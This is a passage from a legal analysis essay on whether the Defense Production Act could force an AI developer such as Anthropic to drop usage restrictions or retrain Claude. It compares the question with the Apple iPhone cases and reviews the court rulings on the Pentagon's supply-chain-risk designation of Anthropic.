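But the president can set conditions only on an allocation. When officials allocated copper in the Korean War, they could require a manufacturer to use its share for shell casings. An order to Anthropic would instead free the Pentagon from conditions that Anthropic had set. The government could argue that the terms on which a customer receives a service are "conditions" in ordinary English, and that Congress let the president choose them. That reading is possible, but it uses "allocate" to mean something other than sharing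 out a supply, and the Pentagon had no shortage of Claude for an allocation to relieve.

Commerce's rule also weakens the government's case. It forbids a firm that receives an allocation order to impose terms that "differ from the person's terms and conditions" in effect before the order. The rule therefore seems to keep a supplier's existing terms in place, and a standard allocation order would leave the usage policy in force. To remove the policy, Commerce would have to include a specific instruction in the order and defend it as a lawful use of the power.

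There is little past practice to go on. Baker wrote that the executive branch appeared not to have used the allocation power since the Korean War, apart from contingency plans for civilian aircraft. The 2020 order restricting exports of masks and gloves is an exception, but it did not control how buyers could use them. Baker mentions a possible argument that the power has lapsed through disuse, but this looks weak because Congress keeps renewing the Act. A developer could make better use of the disuse as evidence that nobody has understood "conditions" in the way the government would need.

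### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

A developer would also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect the government to point to clear authorization from Congress, rather than vague statutory language, when it claims an extraordinary power. In 2023, for instance, the Supreme Court decided that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not allow the government to cancel $430 billion of student debt.

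The doctrine came up again in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), decided on February 20, four days before Hegseth met Amodei. President Trump had imposed tariffs under a 1977 law that lets the president "regulate" imports in a declared emergency. The Court held by 6 to 3 that this power does not include taxing them. The government had by then collected more than $200 billion from the tariffs, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

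A developer could use several of Chief Justice Roberts's arguments. He noted that presidents had regularly used the 1977 law, but never to impose a tariff. Similarly, presidents have constantly used the DPA to give contracts priority, with the Pentagon rating about 300,000 a year by Baker's count, but have apparently never used it to rewrite a seller's terms of use. Roberts also refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, reasoning that a law that deals with major problems does not necessarily give the president every major power its words might cover.

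In the tariff ruling, only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined Chief Justice Roberts in relying on the major questions doctrine. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson found ordinary statutory interpretation sufficient to reach the same result. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court’s Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) describes the majority as sharply divided over the doctrine, and The Regulatory Review calls it "more tenuous" after the ruling. The three dissenters wanted an exception for foreign affairs, so they probably would not be eager to apply the doctrine to military supplies.

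The DPA would also give the government a stronger textual argument than the 1977 law did in the tariff case. The 1977 law does not mention tariffs or duties, whereas Section 101 of the DPA names the powers to compel acceptance and to allocate services, because Congress wrote it to direct the economy. The Court distinguished another trade law partly because it contained "sweeping, discretion-conferring language", which also fairly describes the DPA's allocation clause. Roberts also put great weight on the Constitution giving Congress alone the power to tax, and an order to Anthropic would not impose a tax.

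A judge might not regard this as a major question, because Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was tiny beside the trillions of dollars at stake in the tariff case. Anthropic would have to argue that the claimed power is much larger than the contract, since the same reading would let a president rewrite the terms of any supplier in the country. That argument is reasonable, but the developer's best hope is probably the approach Kagan's group took. A judge who reads "allocate" in its usual sense can rule against the government without using the major questions doctrine.

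### Three orders for the same model

Suppose the Pentagon asks Anthropic for faster access to Claude and accepts the existing usage policy. Anthropic already sells this service on these terms, so it has no good ground to refuse. Rozenshtein calls the priority power the Act's "workhorse" and says agencies regularly use it for software and IT services. If the Pentagon already has a contract, even the narrowest reading of section 101 covers the order. The Pentagon would win easily, but its contract would still prohibit it from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans.

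Suppose the Pentagon orders the same hosted model under an "any lawful use" clause. Anthropic rejects the order because the buyer will not meet its established terms, and Commerce directs it to accept. The government can then argue that it has offered a contract for an existing service to a company capable of performing it. If a court agrees that this is the same service, the government may not need the allocation clause. Rozenshtein reports that Charlie Bullock, lead author of the 2024 survey, has said neither side's argument about contract terms is "a slam dunk".

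The order's purpose would be the government's main difficulty. The president can compel a company to accept an order only to secure priority for it, and the Pentagon was not waiting behind other customers. The allocation power has a similar problem, because the Pentagon was not short of supply. A court that took those purposes seriously would probably rule for Anthropic, but one that deferred to the president on what defense requires could well rule for the government.

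Even if the government won, the clause would permit only lawful uses. Baker doubts that the Act overrides other laws, because Congress normally says so expressly when it intends that. Surveillance statutes would therefore still apply. Claude's trained refusals would also remain, since removing them means changing the model itself, which raises different legal questions.

Finally, the Pentagon might want the same weights moved to its own servers. The government could call the weights "materials", which under the Act include products and technical information "ancillary" to their use, and argue that the order changes only where the model runs. That argument has some force for Claude Gov, because Anthropic already hands that model to the Pentagon or its contractors.

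Letting a cloud partner run a model under license is different from giving the customer a copy to keep. A developer that sells only access could say it does not supply weights. It could also use the own-use ground, if it has not recently sold copies. A developer that publishes its weights, or installs them on customers' machines, would have neither defense. An order to hand over a copy would also look much like requisition, a power the DPA no longer contains, because the government could keep running the model after the contract ended. A court might well refuse to bring that power back through a broad reading of "allocate". Of these three orders, this one seems the hardest to justify under section 101.

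### Taking the order to court

A developer can begin by rejecting the order in writing and giving its reasons. If it has a plausible ground under Commerce's rules, the rejection is not defiance, and the government must then decide openly whether to override it. In an emergency, the developer may have only hours to respond.

Once Commerce or the president insists, a developer that refuses risks prosecution, because willful disobedience is a crime. Rozenshtein, drawing on Bullock, thinks the developer would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask for a temporary restraining order. Complying under protest means providing the service while stating in writing that the developer does so only because of the order and intends to challenge it. A temporary restraining order is a short-term emergency ruling that suspends the government's action while the court considers the case, and courts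 can sometimes grant one within days.

Federal district courts have jurisdiction over disputes under the Act, and Baker reads it as allowing businesses, as well as the government, to seek injunctions. A judge would have little guidance from precedent, because most of the important cases date from the 1950s. To get emergency relief, the developer would have to show that it is likely to win and that waiting would cause harm the court could not later repair. The judge would also consider the public interest and any harm to the government, and courts usually give considerable weight to the military's account of its needs.

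The likely harm depends heavily on what the government orders. If the dispute is over an "any lawful use" clause, a restraining order is easier to grant because the judge could suspend the clause and let the military keep using Claude on the old terms during the case. But the developer might find it harder to prove immediate harm, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses the model. The harm from an order to hand over weights is obvious. A judge could tell the government to delete its copy, but the developer could not easily check that every copy was gone, so it would need a ruling before the transfer.

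The Act's liability shield may not fully protect a developer that complies. Baker argues that it covers breach of commercial contracts but not injury claims, because the section does not mention them. The section's wording is broad enough to support the opposite view. If Baker is right, the government could force a developer to drop its usage limits, and people harmed with the model's help could then sue the developer.

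This uncertainty helps a government that would rather not issue an order. Rozenshtein observes that Hegseth did not need to win in court if the threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior. Without a formal order, Anthropic had no Commerce rule to cite and probably nothing a judge could suspend.

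## Could a developer be ordered to change or retrain its model?

Removing a usage policy only takes a new contract, but changing how the system itself behaves takes technical work. A government might tell the developer to switch off its runtime safeguards or to retrain the model so that it stops refusing certain tasks. The official who told Axios that the Pentagon wanted Claude without any safeguards could have meant either.

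### Switching off the safeguards

Runtime safeguards are separate programs, so a developer can usually turn them off for one customer without changing the model. An order to turn them off would matter mainly to agencies that use the commercial version of Claude, since Claude Gov had almost none.

The developer could argue that an unfiltered service is a new product, because it sells the model and the filters together and Commerce's rules let a firm refuse "a service not performed". That defense would work best for a developer that applies the same safeguards to every customer. Anthropic does not, and the government would point to Claude Gov as proof that the company already sells an unfiltered service. The order would also require little labor, so a judge might well see it as a change of settings and treat it much like the dispute over contract terms.

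The developer would have a better case if the same monitors also protected other people, for example by catching stolen accounts or attacks on its servers.

### Retraining and the word "services"

Retraining is a far bigger demand, and Rozenshtein thinks a retrained model looks much more like a new product than the same model under a looser contract does. Judge Lin's finding that Anthropic can change a deployed model only by training a replacement supports his view. Commerce's rules are also hard to apply to retraining. They cap the price of a rated order at what the firm charges for a comparable unrated one, but nobody has bought a version of Claude without its safety training, so there is no comparable price. They also require a firm delivery date, which is hard to give for research that may not work the first time.

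The government's best reply relies on the definition of "services", which also helps it argue that the Act covers a hosted model. In the U.S. Code's *§ 4552. Definitions*, "services" also includes any effort needed for the "development" of a critical technology item. If the president designated large AI models as a critical technology, the government could call retraining Claude a service that helps develop such an item. Rozenshtein accepts that this argument has a basis in the text but doubts that courts would adopt it.

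Section 101 uses "services" in its allocation clause, but its clause on compelled acceptance refers only to contracts and orders. The definition of "services" therefore helps the government most under the power to distribute services, which is an odd fit for a retraining project that nobody has started. Under the acceptance clause, the definition shows at most that retraining can be the subject of a contract. It does not settle whether a firm must sign a contract for work it has never sold.

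Anthropic's past work for the government complicates its defense. It built Claude Gov for national security customers and adjusted its commercial model after the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention ran into refusals. The government could argue that Anthropic already provides custom development as a service. Anthropic would answer that it chose to make those changes and has never sold the removal of its safety training. That answer seems stronger to me than the government's argument, but a developer that had never customized a model would not need to give it.

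Section 104(b) of the Defense Production Act bars the use of Title I to make a private person assist with chemical or biological warfare capabilities unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he has designated, authorizes it. An order to remove Claude's refusals on biological weapons would probably need that approval, so a procurement officer could not issue it alone. The government could also cite this provision to argue that Congress knew how to protect companies from objectionable work, and did so for these weapons but not for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

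### The iPhone cases of 2015 and 2016

No court has ruled on forced retraining. The closest disputes arose when the government tried to make Apple unlock iPhones. The government relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue orders "necessary or appropriate in aid of their respective jurisdictions". In 1977 the Supreme Court used that law to make a telephone company help the FBI install a device that recorded dialed numbers. Judges have since considered how closely the company is connected to the case, how much the order would burden it, and whether the government needs its help.

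In Brooklyn, drug agents had a warrant to search the iPhone of Jun Feng, a suspected methamphetamine dealer, but could not get past the passcode. Apple had unlocked phones for the government at least 70 times. It told the agents that it would unlock this one too if a court ordered it, and suggested wording for the order. The government applied for the order in October 2015. The magistrate judge, James Orenstein, asked Apple for its views instead of signing, and Apple objected.

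Orenstein (2016) refused the government's request in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc. to Assist* on February 29. He read the All Writs Act as a way to fill gaps that Congress had not foreseen. But Congress had passed several laws on how far companies must help investigators, and had considered a duty of this kind without adopting it. He wrote that the government wanted the court to "give it authority that Congress chose not to confer".

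Orenstein added that he would have refused even if the Act applied. Apple had no part in Feng's crime, and he counted as burdens the staff time required and the damage to Apple's reputation and to its freedom to act on its own values. At the hearing he had asked whether a court could make a drug company supply lethal injections despite its objection to the death penalty, and he held it against the government that it never answered directly. He also doubted that the agents needed Apple, because government lawyers had told another judge in the same district that the government had a tool for bypassing iPhone passcodes.

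The government appealed to a district judge. In April it reported that someone had supplied Feng's passcode, and the judge denied the application as moot, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *In re Order Requiring Apple Inc. to Assist*.

The better-known case concerned an iPhone used by Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers who killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The phone would erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The FBI wanted Apple to write software to disable this protection. Prosecutors applied for an order on February 16, 2016, and magistrate judge Sheri Pym ordered Apple to help that same day, before the company could respond.

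Unlike the Brooklyn request, this one required Apple to build something. A declaration filed with Apple's motion, quoted by Techdirt, estimated that the work would take six to ten employees two to four weeks, and stressed that they would have to write new code, "not just disable existing code functionality". In his own ruling two weeks after Pym's order, Orenstein described the California demand as one for "a brand new product". The distinction between writing new code and disabling existing code would help an AI developer resist retraining, but would hurt it in a dispute over runtime safeguards, where the government may only want something disabled.

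The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016) treated the burden of writing the new software as trivial for a company with 100,000 employees. It argued that appeals courts had already made telephone companies program their computers to trace calls. It also said the software would run only on Farook's phone and would not have to leave Apple's headquarters. A footnote suggested that Apple could instead give the FBI its source code and the electronic signature that iPhones require before running any software, and the FBI would make the changes.

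In its *Government's Status Report* (2016), the U.S. Department of Justice told the court on March 28 that investigators had read the phone's data and no longer needed Apple. Until the previous week, the government had insisted that only Apple could get it into the phone, according to Reuters' *F.B.I. Hacks San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone Without Apple's Help* (2016). The method came from a third party, according to *Apple Challenges FBI* by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. The next day Pym (2016), in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*, withdrew her order and denied both sides' motions as moot. One magistrate had ordered Apple to help and another had refused to issue such an order, but no higher court ruled on either decision.

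### What the DPA changes

Orenstein's main objection was that Congress had never given the government this power. The DPA expressly gives the president power to compel companies, so Rozenshtein thinks the government would have a stronger legal case than the FBI did. Section 101 also has no unreasonable-burden test, so Anthropic could not rely directly on Orenstein's finding that a company's values count as part of the burden, though a judge might still find it persuasive.

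But the DPA's express power to compel some things doesn't settle whether the government can order a developer to change or retrain its model. The statute provides for priority, acceptance and allocation, but doesn't clearly address making a company redesign its product. A judge who shared Orenstein's outlook would tell the government to ask Congress for that power. Rozenshtein expects that courts might balk at an order to build something "fundamentally at odds" with the company's own product, even under a statute like the DPA.

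The facts also differ, partly in Anthropic's favor. Apple's task was small and would have ended once the software let the FBI keep trying passcodes. Retraining a large model could take months and would produce a system that the military could use for any number of tasks. The Pentagon's need would also look weaker than the FBI's, because by the time of the February ultimatum other leading developers had reportedly accepted its terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's company xAI had accepted them for classified work. In the government's favor, Anthropic could retrain a separate military model and leave its commercial customers' version alone, whereas Apple feared that the new software would endanger every iPhone owner.

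### Is training a form of speech?

Apple also argued, in a motion quoted in Quartz's *Apple claims that forcing it to unlock an iPhone violates the First Amendment*, that being made to write software against its will "amounts to compelled speech". The First Amendment stops the government from silencing people and from making them express views they reject. EFF added that Apple would have to sign the code, and so put its name to something it opposed.

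The Justice Department replied that removing a barrier from a phone is conduct, even if an engineer has to write code to do it. It relied on a 2006 case in which the Supreme Court let Congress require law schools to host military recruiters whose policies the schools opposed. The Department argued that nobody would take court-ordered code as Apple's opinion, just as nobody would take the recruiters' presence as the school's, and that only Apple would see the code. Neither court decided the question.

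An AI developer has a better speech argument than Apple did, because a model produces language and its maker writes down the values it should follow. The free speech group FIRE (2026) and four other organizations argued in a brief supporting Anthropic that the company's staff express their own judgments when they choose training data, write Claude's constitution and decide what the model should refuse. In their view, the government cannot make a developer remove safeguards, just as it cannot tell a newspaper which articles to print. The brief also quotes Gilad Abiri, a legal scholar who wrote in 2025 that requiring companies to train models on particular constitutional principles could count as compelled speech.

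The main authority supporting developers is *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media platforms moderate posts. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it selects and arranges other people's posts under its own standards. By the same reasoning, choosing what a model will and won't write might also be expression.

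Several justices were wary of extending this to AI. The majority did not address algorithms that respond only to how users behave. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, wondered whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. Justice Alito, writing for himself and two others, raised a similar doubt about algorithms whose own programmers cannot explain their decisions. Anthropic could answer that it decides what Claude should refuse and publishes its reasons, but that would not resolve the doubt about the many answers nobody at the company foresaw.

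Legal writers also disagree about which parts of an AI system could be speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, argue that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not model weights, which are instructions to a machine. They would also protect a model's output as the user's speech. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison (2025), whom they cite, argue that AI output should not be protected because a model does not intend to say anything.

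Mark and Scher were writing about laws that restrict AI, but their reasoning creates a problem for Anthropic. If the output belongs to the user, the words Claude writes for a Pentagon analyst are the analyst's, and the developer has little to object to. Anthropic would have a stronger claim if it focused on the work of training, because its own employees would have to write examples and instructions that contradict the company's published principles.

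Much would then depend on how the Pentagon worded the order. If it told Anthropic to give Claude "patriotic" values, it would be dictating a viewpoint, and the company would have a strong case. An order that Claude complete a list of targeting tasks would look more like a technical specification. The government could also argue again that only its own staff would read the answers of a model built for the military. FIRE insists that national security does not lower the standard a court must apply, but a judge would first have to find that the order compelled speech.

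A court might avoid the First Amendment question. Judges prefer to read statutes in ways that do not raise serious constitutional doubts, and Orenstein relied on this principle when he read the All Writs Act narrowly. The First Amendment argument may be most useful to Anthropic in the same way, as one more reason for a court to hold that "services" does not include retraining a model against its maker's wishes.

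### The people who would do the work

Even if the government won on every point and obtained an order against a company, the company would still need people to carry it out.

An engineer employed by a developer can quit without disobeying a rated order, because the order binds the employer and Section 101 makes an exception for employment contracts. One who stayed and secretly spoiled the work would run a greater risk, since the criminal penalty covers any person who willfully does what an order prohibits. In principle, a self-employed specialist who sells training work could receive a rated order herself, because the U.S. Code counts an individual as a "person". She could object that the Constitution forbids involuntary servitude, and a court would be very reluctant to make her work.

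Current and former Apple employees told the *New York Times* in March 2016 that engineers might refuse the work or quit if a court ordered it, as Zillman (2016) reported in *Fortune*. The case ended before anyone had to choose. The threat mattered because few people knew the relevant software well. An AI developer may have more employees who could retrain a model, but rivals are eager to hire them, and some joined Anthropic because of its position on safety.

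The Justice Department answered complaints about scarce staff by citing one of the telephone cases, in which the company protested that it would lose "irreplaceable services provided by key personnel" and the court ordered the work anyway. The technicians in that case, though, were only busy with other work. A judge can make a company reassign willing employees, but that does not help if the employees have left.

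A developer that lost its team would have a reasonable defense to prosecution, because the Act punishes only willful disobedience. Under Commerce's rules, it could also offer a later delivery date, perhaps a year away. The government would suspect that managers had encouraged the departures, and the defense would fail if the government could prove it.

Companies that delay obeying a court order can face heavy fines. Riana Pfefferkorn, then a cryptography fellow at Stanford, predicted daily penalties if a judge thought Apple was stalling (*Apple Encryption Engineers, if Ordered to Unlock iPhone, Might Resist*, excerpted by Stanford CIS). *Will Apple Go the Way of Lavabit?* (Elmer-DeWitt, 2016) cited the precedent of Lavabit, a small encrypted email service. In 2013, investigators ordered it to hand over its encryption keys in a case connected to Edward Snowden, who had leaked secret documents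 about government surveillance. Its owner, Ladar Levison, first supplied the keys as eleven pages of nearly illegible print, and the judge imposed a fine for each day of delay. Levison then gave up the keys in usable form and closed the service. An appeals court later upheld the penalties.

Lavabit's resistance was easy to detect because the government could test whether the key worked. Poor work on a model is much harder to prove. Suppose a developer delivers a retrained Claude that still declines one targeting request in twenty, or that has become worse at reading maps. Its engineers may have done the job halfheartedly, or they may have run into a real technical problem, and the judge would need outside experts to tell which. The government could protect itself by writing detailed tests into the order, but it would have to know in advance what it wanted the model to do. I expect half-willing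 compliance to be a bigger obstacle than open defiance, but there is little direct evidence from technology companies apart from Lavabit.

### What an order leaves in place

If a government official took charge of the company, its models would refuse the official's requests just as they refuse any other user's, until somebody retrained them. FIRE's brief cites an Anthropic employee's statement that Claude will refuse to produce material such as child exploitation content "under any circumstances", because of constraints it learned in training.

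If the government had a copy of the weights, it could try to retrain the model itself. In San Bernardino it offered to work from Apple's source code, but it also quoted Apple's view that outsiders would have "insufficient knowledge" of the company's software to succeed. Changing a model is easier in one respect, because a model generally runs whether or not its maker approved the changes, whereas an iPhone rejects software that lacks Apple's signature. Outside engineers routinely adapt models whose weights are public, but they need computing power and suitable data, and they have to test whether the altered model has lost abilities or started to behave unpredictably. The model's developer has a large advantage in this work, particularly for a system that soldiers will rely on.

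Even a successful effort to change a model would give the government only one altered version. Developers replace their models every few months, so a military copy would soon fall behind the commercial one. To keep up, the government would need a new order for each version, or its own research staff and data centers to train successors.

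## Threats and blacklisting in place of compulsion: the Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon never put these DPA arguments to a court. It threatened Anthropic to get the terms it wanted, and when the company refused, it used its power as a buyer. Hegseth excluded Claude from military systems and told the military's other suppliers to stop dealing with Anthropic. Two courts then reached opposite results on whether these actions were legal.

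### How the talks broke down

The relationship had been good. American intelligence and defense agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Both of the restrictions later in dispute were already in force at the time of the July 2025 agreement. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

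The dispute began in the fall of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Over the winter, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs Pentagon research and engineering. A promise to obey the law did not reassure Amodei about surveillance, because he thought AI made things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen.

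Michael later said that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders wanted the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the limits. He described this as asking for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy. Even so, an officer might well dislike having to call a supplier during a mission.

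Hegseth then issued his "any lawful use" memorandum on January 9, 2026. Michael kept negotiating, but any exception for Anthropic would now contradict the secretary's policy.

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. He threatened to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and every other agency if it did not accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on February 27. He said he might instead turn to the DPA. He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure.

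Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Hegseth then announced the supply chain designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have stopped a caterer at an army base from paying for a Claude subscription.

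Agencies began complying within hours. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, suspended all Anthropic models on its AI service. State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The following week, the agency responsible for the nuclear stockpile sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

The Pentagon wrote up its reasons afterwards. Michael finished a four-page risk memorandum on March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within two days, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products "as soon as practical" and within 180 days at the latest, according to the order quoted in Bot Mutiny.

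### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth based the designation on two laws that Congress wrote to keep dangerous products out of sensitive government computer systems. Both use the term "supply chain risk" but define it differently.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defense legislation of 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
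| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, or otherwise subverting a system | Sabotage, maliciously introducing unwanted functions, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating a product |
| What it protects | National security systems | Information technology that an agency buys or that its contractors use for it |
| Advance notice to the supplier | Not in the statute | Yes, unless there is an urgent national security interest |
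| Where the supplier can sue | Federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome for Anthropic | Won, August 27, 2026 | Lost, September 25, 2026 |

Under either law, the official must find in writing that exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Neither law supports a ban as broad as the one in Hegseth's post. Just Security, a site on national security law, describes section 3252 as a tailored power for protecting the military's most sensitive systems. Section 4713 is broader but covers only work done for the agency.

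Anthropic had to sue twice because Congress gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive jurisdiction over challenges under section 4713. It filed both cases on March 9. In California it challenged the section 3252 designation, the president's order and Hegseth's post. Parloff, who covered the California hearing for the legal site Lawfare, also attributes the parallel cases to the two statutes.

On March 26 Judge Lin blocked all three actions before her while the case continued, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the section 4713 exclusion. The judges called Anthropic's likely losses a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", and they did not want to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. From then on, a court order protected Anthropic's business with the rest of the government but not with the military.

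### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin's main finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. The First Amendment forbids officials to retaliate against people for what they say in public. Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial reason for those actions.

The government argued that a company negotiating a contract is not engaging in protected speech. Judge Lin answered that Amodei had been discussing how far the government should go in using powerful AI, which is a matter of public concern wherever it comes up. For evidence of motive, she could quote the officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael had written in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because of the company's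 "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same to a company that quietly refused the clause. Lin thought it had failed to prove this, partly because the restrictions had been in place for two years without alarming anyone. She also cited a filing in which government lawyers worried that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract said, and took it as a concession that signing on February 27 would not have protected the company. That inference is open to doubt, since a company that had just accepted the Pentagon's terms would have looked less likely to sabotage its systems. Her evidence from the officials' own statements is much stronger.

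She also found that the government had violated due process, the constitutional right to notice and a chance to respond before losing something important. A hearing would have been useful because Anthropic had an answer to one of the government's claims. Michael's memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation, and he repeated the warning in a sworn declaration on March 17. Anthropic showed that it had no access to deployed models, and Michael's next declaration, a week later, covered only the risk of tampering with future versions.

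Lin held that section 3252 covers covert acts by an adversary, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term. The Pentagon had also skipped steps that Congress and its own rules required. Hegseth's letters to congressional committees did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

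Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported the ban on "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, and they did not try to defend it. Anthropic lost on one argument, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said that the Pentagon may end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully and choose another supplier.

### The D.C. Circuit and the meaning of "manipulate"

A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2 to 1 for the government. Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

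Anthropic argued that section 4713 protects against hostile states and other bad actors, and does not cover an American company with no ties to an adversary. The majority rejected any requirement of bad motive. Katsas wrote that what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), an analysis by a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in the case, sets out the reasoning. Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow". Under those definitions, a developer that trains a model to refuse a task has manipulated the product to deny the customer a function.

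The wording gives this reading some support. Congress put "maliciously" in front of only one item on the list, which suggests that the others do not require malice, and it wrote "any person" where the older law has "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and judges usually read a catch-all phrase as covering things similar to the items before it. Few people would say that a supplier manipulates a product by building it to do what its public documents describe.

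Henderson took that side, concluding from the text and the legislative history that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" and "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She also warned that, under the majority's definition, a contractor able and willing to enforce a restriction poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation once the Pentagon considers the restriction unreasonable.

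Her warning would apply well beyond AI. A satellite company whose software blurs certain sites, or a drone maker whose aircraft will not fly near airports, also uses its control over its product to withhold a function. Such companies would have to rely on the statute's other conditions, that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would work. But the majority thought judges owe the Pentagon "more deference" when it assesses national security, so in practice those conditions may not stop a determined secretary.

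Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress's own words point to different threats. Frazier accepts that legislative history is weaker evidence than the text, but it is most useful when a word such as "manipulate" has two possible meanings.

The D.C. Circuit majority cited two facts to support the exclusion, Claude's trained refusals and a recent dispute over whether the usage policy barred Claude from an overseas military operation. It concluded that the dispute had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

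Lin had examined the same incident and thought it trivial. An unnamed Anthropic executive had asked a Pentagon software vendor about a use of Claude. Nobody recorded what the concern was, and Michael identified nothing Anthropic did to stop the use. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The incident is weak evidence of danger, though a military planner might reasonably ask what would happen if Anthropic objected next time.

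At the oral argument in May, Katsas and Rao had seemed more worried about AI in general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Rao as saying, "This is a fundamental black box." That argument would apply to every large model, and in California the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than its competitors. The written opinion is more persuasive when it relies on restrictions that Anthropic chose.

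### What remains in force

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested. Lin interpreted a law that refers to adversaries and the D.C. Circuit interpreted one that refers to any person, so both could be right about the statutes. Lin also reviewed a presidential order to the whole government and a ban on private business, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain.

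The two courts' constitutional rulings are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Hegseth acted mainly because Anthropic had criticized the government in public, while the D.C. Circuit majority found that he acted because the company would not sign a term he considered essential. Hegseth made both designations on the same day, so he is unlikely to have had a different motive for each. On due process, the majority was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to respond afterwards, whereas Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before Anthropic could respond.

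For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and stop contractors from using it in their work for the Pentagon. Under Lin's ruling, officials cannot enforce the government-wide ban or bar contractors from dealing with Anthropic in their other business.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree to rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed panel rulings that favored the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and full courts rehear very few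 of the cases that panels decide.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on April 2. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Lin's August ruling has made this appeal largely moot, because a final judgment normally replaces a preliminary injunction. To overturn the August ruling, the government would need to appeal it separately.

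Neither court ruled on an order under the DPA, and Lin mentioned the threat to use it only as evidence that officials did not really fear Anthropic. The D.C. Circuit decided that the Pentagon may refuse to buy a product with restrictions it dislikes. A different statute governs whether the government may force a company to sell the product without those restrictions.

In a DPA case, the government would still cite the D.C. Circuit's reluctance to interfere with military supply in wartime. A developer would cite Lin's opinion if the order came soon after its executives had criticized the administration.

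### An essential company and a security risk

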